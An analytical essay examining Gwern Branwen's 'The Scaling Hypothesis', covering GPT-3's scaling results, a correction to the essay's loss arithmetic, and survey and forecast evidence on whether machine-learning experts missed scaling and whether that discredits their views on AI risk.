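# Gwern's argument that machine-learning experts missed scaling and should not be deferred to

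## What did Gwern argue about scaling and about the experts?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* is a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen about why neural networks become more capable as they get larger, and why most machine-learning specialists did not expect this. Gwern wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anyone had trained. The essay's most contentious claim is that specialists who had missed something so large had nothing informative to tell the public about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction.

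Gwern Branwen is the pen name of a writer who runs Gwern.net, a donor-funded website of essays on AI, statistics, genetics and psychology. By May 2020 the site's newsletter had outgrown a mailing service limited to 5,000 subscribers.

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, though OpenAI had barely changed the design.

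GPT-3 surprised people because it could attempt a new task with no further training if a user wrote solved examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 in the researchers' tests. It answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% with examples, up from the previous record of 68.0%. It still did badly at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gwern calls learning from the prompt "meta-learning" and stresses that nobody had built it into the design.

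### The scaling law and the loss calculation

Scaling means making a neural network larger and training it on more data with more computation. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error as a function of its size, its data or its training compute (the total calculation used to train it). Error is usually measured by the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next.

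*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) came out a few months before GPT-3 and reported on many language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell along a smooth power law as size, data or compute grew, while the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Brown and colleagues then extended the trend across two more orders of magnitude of compute and saw only small departures from it. Gwern was referring to this trend when writing that the curves were not bending.

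The formula in the essay is

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

where *L* is the loss and *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives about 1.24. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive: each tenfold increase in compute takes only about 10% off the loss.

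Gwern also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this mistakenly compares figures in different units. Gwern read GPT-2's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left for the next token, off a chart as about 10 and took the logarithm to base 2, which gives 3.32 *bits*. The 1.73 is in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, restate the GPT-3 formula in nats per token. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Kaplan and colleagues' separate formula for model size, (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>, also gives 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters.

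| | Loss in nats per token | Loss in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute (extrapolated) | 1.24 | 1.80 |

So the true drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about 25%, though this is approximate because the two models were probably not tested on the same text. The correction doesn't weaken Gwern's argument. Gwern asks what another 30% improvement might bring if a 50% improvement had brought so much. In the corrected units, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 28%, about as much as the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had just astonished people.

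A more serious weakness is that the formula has no floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can drive the loss to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten eventually. Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant, which represents the floor, to images and video but could not yet estimate the constant for language. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers included a constant when they forecast the loss of GPT-3's successor, and they predicted the final loss accurately from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The general method held up, but the specific figure of 1.24 is probably too low. The missing floor matters most for a footnote in which Gwern guesses that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human and calculates that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times its compute. Gwern rightly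 calls this extrapolation irresponsible.

Gwern acknowledges that this arithmetic doesn't show which abilities a given loss will bring. On whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, Gwern writes in the essay, "Not that I know of." In a later online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, Gwern suggested that this is because the smooth loss curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate, abrupt breakthroughs.

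### Strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, with no new designs. Gwern argues from text prediction. A model first learns the frequencies of letters, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. After these easy gains, the remaining errors can be removed only with some grasp of the subject, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead.

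These errors are rare, so fixing them barely lowers the average loss. Gwern estimates that always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, improves a model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character. A large gain in understanding may therefore reduce the loss only slightly. Gwern also says that networks are "lazy" and will memorise if they can, but that with enough varied data, memorising becomes harder than learning a general method, such as doing arithmetic to predict sums.

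Gwern did not find this line of thought convincing before GPT-3. The essay lists ways it might have failed. The world might not have contained enough text, the models might have needed to be unimaginably larger, or the architecture might have stalled at a poor level of performance whatever anyone did. Only the GPT-3 experiment settled the question, and it did so for GPT-3's abilities, not for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can.

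Gwern attributes the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. On this view, AGI needs the right algorithms, which researchers must find piece by piece, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time, and can then scale up. Size still matters a great deal, but there is no reason to spend millions on one simple network in the hope that the other pieces will emerge inside it.

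Gwern uses the distinction to explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 when richer rivals did not. Gwern writes that the rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". DeepMind had Google's money and a plan that it expected to take decades, so it felt no hurry. Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, was too practical and too close to products such as Google Translate. OpenAI had fewer people and no such patron. It could not hope to beat DeepMind using the same approach, so it bet on scale and set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for it.

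The cost figures fit this account because they show that money was not the obstacle. Gwern puts GPT-3's training at roughly $5 million, and its compute at only about twice what OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The contributions list in Brown and colleagues' paper also supports the claim about OpenAI. It credits Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling such models, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant one would keep improving. The evidence about DeepMind is weaker, because Gwern was judging the laboratory's beliefs from outside, through its publications, interviews and the mood of machine-learning Twitter, and was unsure what Shane Legg, one of its founders, thought. DeepMind published its own study of a very large language model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), about a year and a half after GPT-3.

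### The case against the experts

Gwern does not lay the argument about experts out in steps. It comes apart fairly cleanly into five premises and a conclusion, most of them in the essay's abstract and in a part headed "Critiquing the Critics":

1. A few connectionists, who had long held that intelligence could come from large networks of simple units, foresaw the course of events.
2. Eminent and respected researchers said that brute force would fail.
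3. Few of them have admitted the error or tried to explain it.
4. They gave no numerical forecasts and had no model of how AI progress happens.
5. They would have made the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

Therefore their comments on AI risk are "meaningless".

Gwern's main example of foresight is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec argued that AI had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because it lacked hardware, and that the next 50 would go much faster. He expected that supercomputers would be powerful enough early on, but that their owners would reserve them for prestigious work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was powerful enough. He predicted that affordable machines would reach a level somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s, and that machines would rival a human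 in the 2020s. Gwern compares these predictions with what happened. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that usually marks the start of the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. GPT-3 followed in 2020.

That is an impressive record on the price of computation, but the passages Gwern cites contain much less about what people would run on the hardware, and nothing about predicting text. Gwern names others who continued to believe in scaling, among them Jürgen Schmidhuber, Legg, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and concludes that events were easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". But that required knowing in advance who those people were, and at first Gwern did not. Gwern concedes having been highly sceptical of the scaling advocates between 2004 and 2010, on first becoming interested in AI, but found their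 hypothesis more plausible every year after that. Even in 2020 Gwern expected a model nearer 100 billion parameters and thought the curves had begun to bend. Gwern writes, "I was wrong and they were right", the sort of admission Gwern demands of others.

Gwern is much kinder to the people who missed it in an earlier draft, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. He asks there, "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?", and answers that the field was in an "epistemic trap". Very general methods do worst when computers are weak, because a researcher can always beat them by building human knowledge into a narrower system. The general methods then lose funding and look useless, and their supporters cannot prove otherwise until hardware becomes so cheap that someone can succeed almost by accident. If this is right, many of the sceptics were responding sensibly to the evidence they had, which is hard to reconcile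 with the essay's view that the critics deserve "shame and humiliation".

Gwern says that people predicting failure routinely warned of hype and a coming "AI winter" in 2014, 2015 and 2016, but the passage names none of them. Brown and colleagues provide one case, quoting researchers who noticed in 2020 that doubling model size gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then gained 8 points on the same test without examples and 18 with them. One case cannot show how common the opinion was. Establishing that would take surveys and dated statements.

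The complaint about missing forecasts has more substance. Gwern asks anyone still certain that AGI is decades away what specific task or number would change their mind. In December 2020 he noted that almost no researcher would go on record about what models of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do. But nearly everyone fails this standard. Believers in scaling had a quantitative forecast of the loss, which was a real achievement and more than their critics had, but they didn't forecast the abilities. Gwern didn't either, and his answer to what a better model would gain is "I don't know."

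The conclusion depends mainly on the fifth premise. A statement is evidence for a claim only if people would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. Gwern is in effect asserting that experts would be equally likely to offer reassurance either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so hearing it should not make a listener more or less worried. Gwern's premise is about the scaling hypothesis but the conclusion is about AI risk, so the argument also needs a link between the two. Gwern supports the premise by describing researchers' motives, writing that they seem mainly concerned to support the status quo, calm the public and stay respectable.

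### The "voice of authority"

Gwern develops that account of motive in the essay's closing passage, a litany about a "voice of authority" that tells people not to panic. Someone speaking in this voice explains why the new thing cannot happen and considers only the ways it might fail. They never give a number that events could falsify, distrust lines on graphs, worry about their public image and will not say what fact would change their mind. Gwern's heading for the idea is "Phatic, not predictive". Phatic speech, such as remarks about the weather, serves a social purpose and conveys little information.

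Gwern's historical example is a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the atomic bomb, titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Some physicists had stopped discussing the subject in public, which made people nervous, and the article advised readers to stop worrying and get some sleep. The British bomb project had already begun, and the first bomb was built five years later. Gwern hears the same tone in official statements from the first three months of 2020.

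The claim about incentives is plausible, because a respected scientist who wrongly predicts catastrophe damages their reputation in a way that a reassuring colleague may never do. The claim about tone is weaker. Gwern gives cases in which calm people were wrong but doesn't count the cases in which they were right, and there have been many false alarms. Gwern also says the tone is the same whether the speaker is right or wrong. If so, hearing it is no sign that the speaker is wrong, yet Gwern ends the essay by inviting readers to listen for it.

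Another atomic anecdote in the essay seems a closer parallel to scaling. Edward Teller recalled Niels Bohr arguing in 1939 that nobody could separate the rare uranium a bomb required without turning the country into a giant factory. Years later Bohr pointed out that America had done just that. His objection was substantive rather than phatic. He had named a specific obstacle and judged its size about right, but he misjudged how much people would be willing to spend to overcome it.

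### Which parts date from 2020

Gwern has kept editing the essay, so not everything in it can be treated as a view from 2020. The discussion of GPT-3 first appeared in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), which now redirects readers to the essay. A bibliographic entry dates Branwen's *The scaling hypothesis* to 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI's researchers posted the GPT-3 paper, but much of the text was written later. The passage on rival laboratories refers to "a quarter year" since GPT-3 and, further on, to 26 October. The critique of the experts, including the "voice of authority", appears to date from 2020, because it describes 1998 as 22 years ago and the early months of the pandemic as "this year".

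Other parts are certainly newer. An appendix on whether language models act as agents discusses later systems such as SayCan, which connected a language model to a robot. The essay links to a May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, in which Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the GPT-3 paper. After the question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards vastly larger systems, a bracketed note dated 19 October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes". The abstract, which contains the word "meaningless", mentions people trying GPT-3 for themselves, so Gwern wrote at least that part of it after OpenAI opened limited public access in the summer of 2020.

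## Did machine-learning researchers in fact miss scaling?

Machine-learning researchers had known for years before GPT-3 that networks make smaller errors when they train on more data, and several groups had measured the effect. Far fewer expected how much a network could do once its errors were small enough. Gwern doesn't distinguish between the two and offers little evidence about either, naming few critics and telling readers to look through machine-learning Twitter for disdain for scaling.

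### Before GPT-3

The best evidence that the scaling curves were publicly known comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found that error fell as a power law as the training set grew, in vision, language and speech. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Two and a half years before GPT-3, they concluded that their results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling". *The Scaling Hypothesis* credits this work, but only in an aside about Chinese companies.

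Besides Baidu's team, three groups reported power laws between 2015 and 2018, according to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which also lists studies of the benefits of more data going back to 2001. All this work concerned error on tasks the researchers had chosen in advance. Nobody could tell from error curves like these that a text predictor would learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

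Several laboratories were also building larger models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who works with language models, pointed to a list of earlier models in the GPT-3 paper. Transformers, the type of network GPT-3 uses, had already grown eightyfold, from 213 million parameters in the original version to 17 billion in Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with models of 8 and 11 billion in between.

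Some of the doubt was about money. Jérôme Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that more compute still brought gains. But the compute behind the best systems had been growing tenfold a year, and he called keeping that up "just not possible". According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP: AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019), he also thought that Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford to spend on one experiment. He was right that growth would slow, since GPT-3 needed little more compute than AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. But like Bohr on uranium, he badly underestimated how much people would spend to overcome a real obstacle.

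### First reactions to GPT-3

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern writes that "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" was the consensus in May 2020. The phrase is the title of a single blog post by nostalgebraist, which isn't enough to show a consensus. Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, attacked the post in the comments. Gwern also notes that the GPT-3 paper won a Best Paper award half a year later, and takes this as a sign that researchers were pretending they had known all along, but it might equally mean that many of them were impressed.

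The post makes a narrower complaint than its title suggests. nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 had already shown what very large transformers could do, so GPT-3 only confirmed a known trend. The paper's main novelty was prompting with worked examples, and the evidence for it looked thin. On one set of language tests, scores rose with the first example and then hardly moved. For arithmetic, the researchers gave the model 50 solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what it could learn from the fiftieth that it hadn't learned from the first 49. A more interesting result was that GPT-3 could use an invented word such as "farduddle" correctly after reading a definition, but this rested on six trials.

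In the comments, nostalgebraist went further and predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning (training a model further on a particular task) to prompting. The prediction was wrong, because most people now use language models by prompting them, although companies first fine-tune the models to follow instructions. Nostalgebraist later stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was "about the least interesting transformer paper" imaginable. OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 as a service that people prompt had completely surprised nostalgebraist.

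Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, were harsher. Their August 2020 article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis 2020) gave examples of GPT-3 failing at everyday reasoning. Given a story in which someone added a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, the model continued, "You are now dead." Given another in which a lawyer's suit was stained but his bathing suit was clean, it wrote that he wore the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". In fact the number of parameters had grown about a hundredfold, and the data had grown much less.

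Marcus and Davis anticipated the obvious reply that a better prompt would get a better answer. GPT-3 did get the juice question right when a longer prompt asked it to judge whether mixtures were dangerous. But they argued that a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which wording to trust. This was a fair description of GPT-3 but a vague forecast, because they concluded that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence" without saying how much better a model would have to become to prove them wrong. Still, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists the results of all 157 tests, which anyone can repeat on a later model, while Gwern's "voice of authority" never offers anything as checkable.

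In October 2020, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared the scaling of language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon", as quoted in The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020). His immediate evidence was a trial by the medical technology firm Nabla, in which GPT-3 handled simple office tasks but made basic errors in diagnosis and gave reckless mental-health advice. His comparison implies that bigger models will keep setting records, but he denied that the records lead to intelligent machines and did not say what would make him reconsider.

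### Would a lower loss make models smarter?

The most careful sceptical argument from these years is also nostalgebraist's, in a long unfinished draft signed nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. It begins by setting out the argument for scaling in four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the floor set by the unpredictability of text.
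3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because predicting an advanced mathematics textbook perfectly requires the knowledge to write one.
4. Models get smarter fast enough, at sizes people can actually build, for this to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted everything except the last step. If ten times more compute makes a model noticeably smarter, then scaling is a pressing matter. If it takes a hundred further tenfold increases, the argument can be perfectly sound and of no practical interest.

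Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist questioned how anyone could know. OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by prompting it, and training had rewarded the model for continuing text plausibly, mistakes included, rather than for being right. nostalgebraist wanted tests that reward the subject for showing an ability, as food at the end of a maze does. Fine-tuning provides such a reward, and comparing GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model gave an odd result. On most tasks, a prompted GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to reveal most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little.

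Experiments by another writer, janus, suggested that worked examples in a translation prompt mostly showed GPT-3 that the task was translation, which it could already do. Larger models might therefore score better partly because they were better at identifying the task the tester intended.

nostalgebraist had also read tens of thousands of samples of machine-written text and had come to distrust talk of models "knowing" things. The larger models kept making sense for longer, then broke down just as badly. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. GPT-4, on this view, would do the same thing a little less often. Future models would be "highly impactful, but banal": they would automate routine writing, and not much would come of their abstract reasoning.

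That is a proper forecast, and on abstract reasoning it failed. In notes added in November 2021, nostalgebraist acknowledged that some of the arguments for it had been undermined before the draft appeared. A paper from March 2021 had described a better way to test GPT models. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, whereas the draft had argued that models improve gradually at everything. Still, the doubt was reasonable in 2021. Nobody, including Gwern, had a formula connecting loss to abilities, and belief in the fourth step rested heavily on a single comparison between two models. It is hard to describe the forecast as something a person would have said whether or not scaling worked.

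### What language researchers believed in 2022

A handful of quotations can't show what a field thinks, so the best source is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. It reports the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for NLP's main publications in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. The sample leaned towards Americans, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter.

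Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. More than 72% thought the field was putting too much emphasis on scale. About half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as representations of syntax, and about half thought it would require strong assumptions built in by experts. About 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on recent linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the leading systems of 2022 barely did so.

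So Gwern was right that most specialists, in this field at least, rejected something close to the strong scaling hypothesis. But the survey statement was worded so strongly that a researcher who expected scaling to solve nine in ten important problems would have had to disagree with it. Many respondents still took AI's progress and risks seriously. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, which respondents defined for themselves, and 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

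In 2022, Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. For the item on scaling, the average guess was 47%, nearly three times the true figure and the largest error in the survey. If specialists misjudged their own colleagues this badly, an outsider's impression of machine-learning Twitter in 2020 is weak evidence of what the field believed. However, many researchers still doubted scaling after ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

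### Forecasts of what AI would do, and when

Surveys by AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, go back further and collected forecasts rather than opinions. In 2016 Grace emailed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The 2022 edition repeated the questions, and 17% of those contacted replied. The October 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents.

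The headline results depend heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace asked some questions about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. For questions about when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation, the median was 2138. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later. In 2023 the medians were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart. This inconsistency is better evidence for Gwern's charge that experts had no model of AI progress than anything in his essay.

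The surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the forecasts with events and judged the 2016 panel "just right". The panel had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander thought it did. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later.

The article's table doesn't quite match that count, as it has six early milestones and eight late ones, one of them late by only half a year. Two of the early ones, transcribing accented speech and building a three-dimensional model from a video, appear as not yet achieved in Alexander's table for 2022. Marking them as unachieved in both years leaves the 2016 panel with four early and eight late. These experts were, if anything, too optimistic about the nearer milestones. They had expected machines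 to fold laundry, run telephone banking and beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds by about 2022.

The 2022 panel did much worse in Alexander's scoring, with nine milestones reached earlier than it predicted and none later. This is partly because every median forecast in the 2022 survey was for 2024 or later, so no milestone could be late when the article appeared in June 2023. The early milestones are harder to excuse, because the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Three had already been reached when Grace sent out the survey, including poker at the level of a World Series champion, which AI achieved in 2019 and the panel expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years, within three months of the survey's close.

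The same kind of expert did well in 2016 and badly in 2022, and Alexander suspects that respondents were not really forecasting in either year. On his account, they gave a few years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and about fifty for hard ones, whatever year it was. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. The habit happened to give good answers for the medium tasks in 2016, but by 2022 those tasks were months away or already done.

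### The mathematics forecasts

The 2016 panel's longest forecasts were still unresolved when Alexander wrote, so they couldn't count against it. One of them predicted when AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and that date has since turned out to be decades too late. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best human contestant scored 90.

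| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

The 2016 panel expected the Putnam to take 35 years, and it took nine. Alexander's "just right" verdict covered only tasks that the panel expected within about a decade, not the Putnam. One contest isn't enough to judge the long forecasts, but the miss is consistent with Alexander's suspicion that respondents put anything that sounded hard decades away.

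By 2022, though, researchers' median forecast for the Putnam had moved earlier by 24 years, to within two years of the correct date, and their median for theorems by 29. Gwern complains in the abstract of *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers "do not learn from any falsified predictions", but on mathematics they changed their minds a good deal before the Putnam forecast had failed.

The Putnam result is also better evidence about timing than about scaling. DeepSeek's model differs from GPT-3 in more than size. Companies now train their models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions, and let them work on a problem for hours or days. A researcher who said in 2022 that established techniques would not be enough could point to those additions, and a believer in scaling could answer that they too work by putting more compute into a neural network.

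Overall, the evidence that researchers forecast badly is stronger than the evidence that they disbelieved in scaling. Their forecasts changed with the wording of the question, and were somewhat too optimistic about laundry and telephone banking and decades too late on the Putnam. The only good evidence that a majority disbelieved in scaling comes from 2022 and concerns one branch of the field and a very strong claim, so we can only guess what most researchers thought in 2015 or early 2020. Gwern's premise that eminent people said brute force would fail is true of LeCun and Marcus if "fail" means falling short of real intelligence, but neither denied that bigger models would be better.

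## Does missing scaling make experts' views on AGI and AI risk less credible?

Several well-known writers now hold experts' missed forecasts about deep learning against them, but most draw a weaker conclusion than Gwern does. They argue that AI will probably overcome whatever obstacle the experts name next, but they don't go as far as calling experts' comments on AI risk meaningless.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he discussed the argument that AGI is decades away because current systems need far more training data than humans do and learn little once in use. He said that claims of this kind have a "very terrible track record". He recalled that eminent experts had said deep learning couldn't reason about causes or had no common sense, and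 that AI showed both abilities within a few years. He added that when AI overcomes a supposed limit, people often credit a new paradigm and say their claim was only about the old one.

Kokotajlo's case also rested on the money going into AI and on how often major new ideas had arrived in the past decade. He still gave a 30–40% chance that the current paradigm would peter out within a few years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, is less guarded. His 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" argues that AGI could arrive by 2027. In passages quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he tells readers to trust the trendlines, because sceptics keep saying what deep learning won't be able to do and "have been quickly proven wrong". *Where AI predictions go wrong* (2024), Kelsey Piper's response to the essay for Vox, partly agrees. Experts used to tell her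 that deep learning could never be used for programming, which became one of its strengths. She thinks this "decidedly mixed track record" should make sceptics less sure of themselves, but she finds Aschenbrenner overconfident too.

Of the journalists, Dylan Matthews goes furthest, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and wrote an article regretting how much they talked about AI risk. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it. He now thinks those scientists were poor guides, because most of them didn't foresee how far deep learning would scale, and he trusts the people who were worried in 2015 "much, much more". He calls this a blunt heuristic and discloses that he now works for the foundation formerly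 called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

Piper and Matthews don't mention Gwern, and Kokotajlo cited nobody when he made the point, so people seem to arrive at the argument independently of *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern's version is distinctive for its fifth premise, that experts would have said the same reassuring things whatever the truth was.

### What follows if reassurance is uninformative

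Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then hears experts say that there is nothing to worry about. If experts would say so with probability 95% whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 20%. If they would say so with probability 60% when the danger is real and 95% when it isn't, the new figure is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.60}{0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.12}{0.88} \approx 14\%$$

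So even fairly informative reassurance from experts doesn't change the listener's view much. It would make the listener more worried only if experts were *more* likely to offer it when the danger is real, which nobody has argued.

The premise also has a consequence that is awkward for people who worry about AI. Suppose that experts who don't reassure the public warn it instead. The same numbers then fix what a warning is worth:

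| Chance of reassurance if the danger is real | Chance of reassurance if it isn't | Listener's figure after reassurance | Listener's figure after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 95% | 14% | 67% |

In the first row, experts warn 5% of the time in either case, so a warning is as uninformative as a reassurance. Anyone who takes the fifth premise literally must therefore also ignore Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who now say that AI could endanger civilisation. A defender of Gwern could reply that warnings are worth hearing because scientists risk their reputations by giving them. But that would mean that what experts say depends partly on what they have found out, so their reassurances must be worth something too.

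The claim about incentives has independent support in a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In its chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell write that after several "winters" brought on by over-promising, the field learned to avoid speculating about the future, and that many machine-learning researchers wouldn't even describe their work as artificial intelligence. A habit like that would keep researchers quiet about a distant danger whether or not the danger was real.

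But the habit has weakened as AI has improved. Many leading researchers signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how he changed his mind during the pandemic and took a temporary post at OpenAI to work on safety. People who would have said the same thing whatever happened would not have changed their positions like this. The fifth premise may have been roughly true of the field's public statements in 2015, but it describes them poorly now.

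### Judging capabilities and judging danger

Someone can be wrong about what AI will be able to do and right about its dangers. Russell, one of the best-known academics warning about AI, is a good example. He and Conitzer argue in a chapter that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue goals that conflict with ours. Yet he also doubts scaling. TechSpot reported that he told New Scientist the vast investments in it had always seemed misplaced to him. By Gwern's track-record test, the public should discount Russell's warnings along with other experts' reassurances.

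Some reassurance about AI risk depends on a forecast of capabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and they were more likely than the rest to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of 0.33). A bad record on timing matters a great deal for this group. But 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. That is a claim about control, and underestimating GPT-3 has little bearing on whether it is true.

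Field proposes a different reason to discount experts who aren't worried about AI risk, which is that many of them don't know the arguments. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew nothing about it beyond the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The less familiar people were with the term, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

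The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, although Field calls the link strong. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of the whole sample thought they should.

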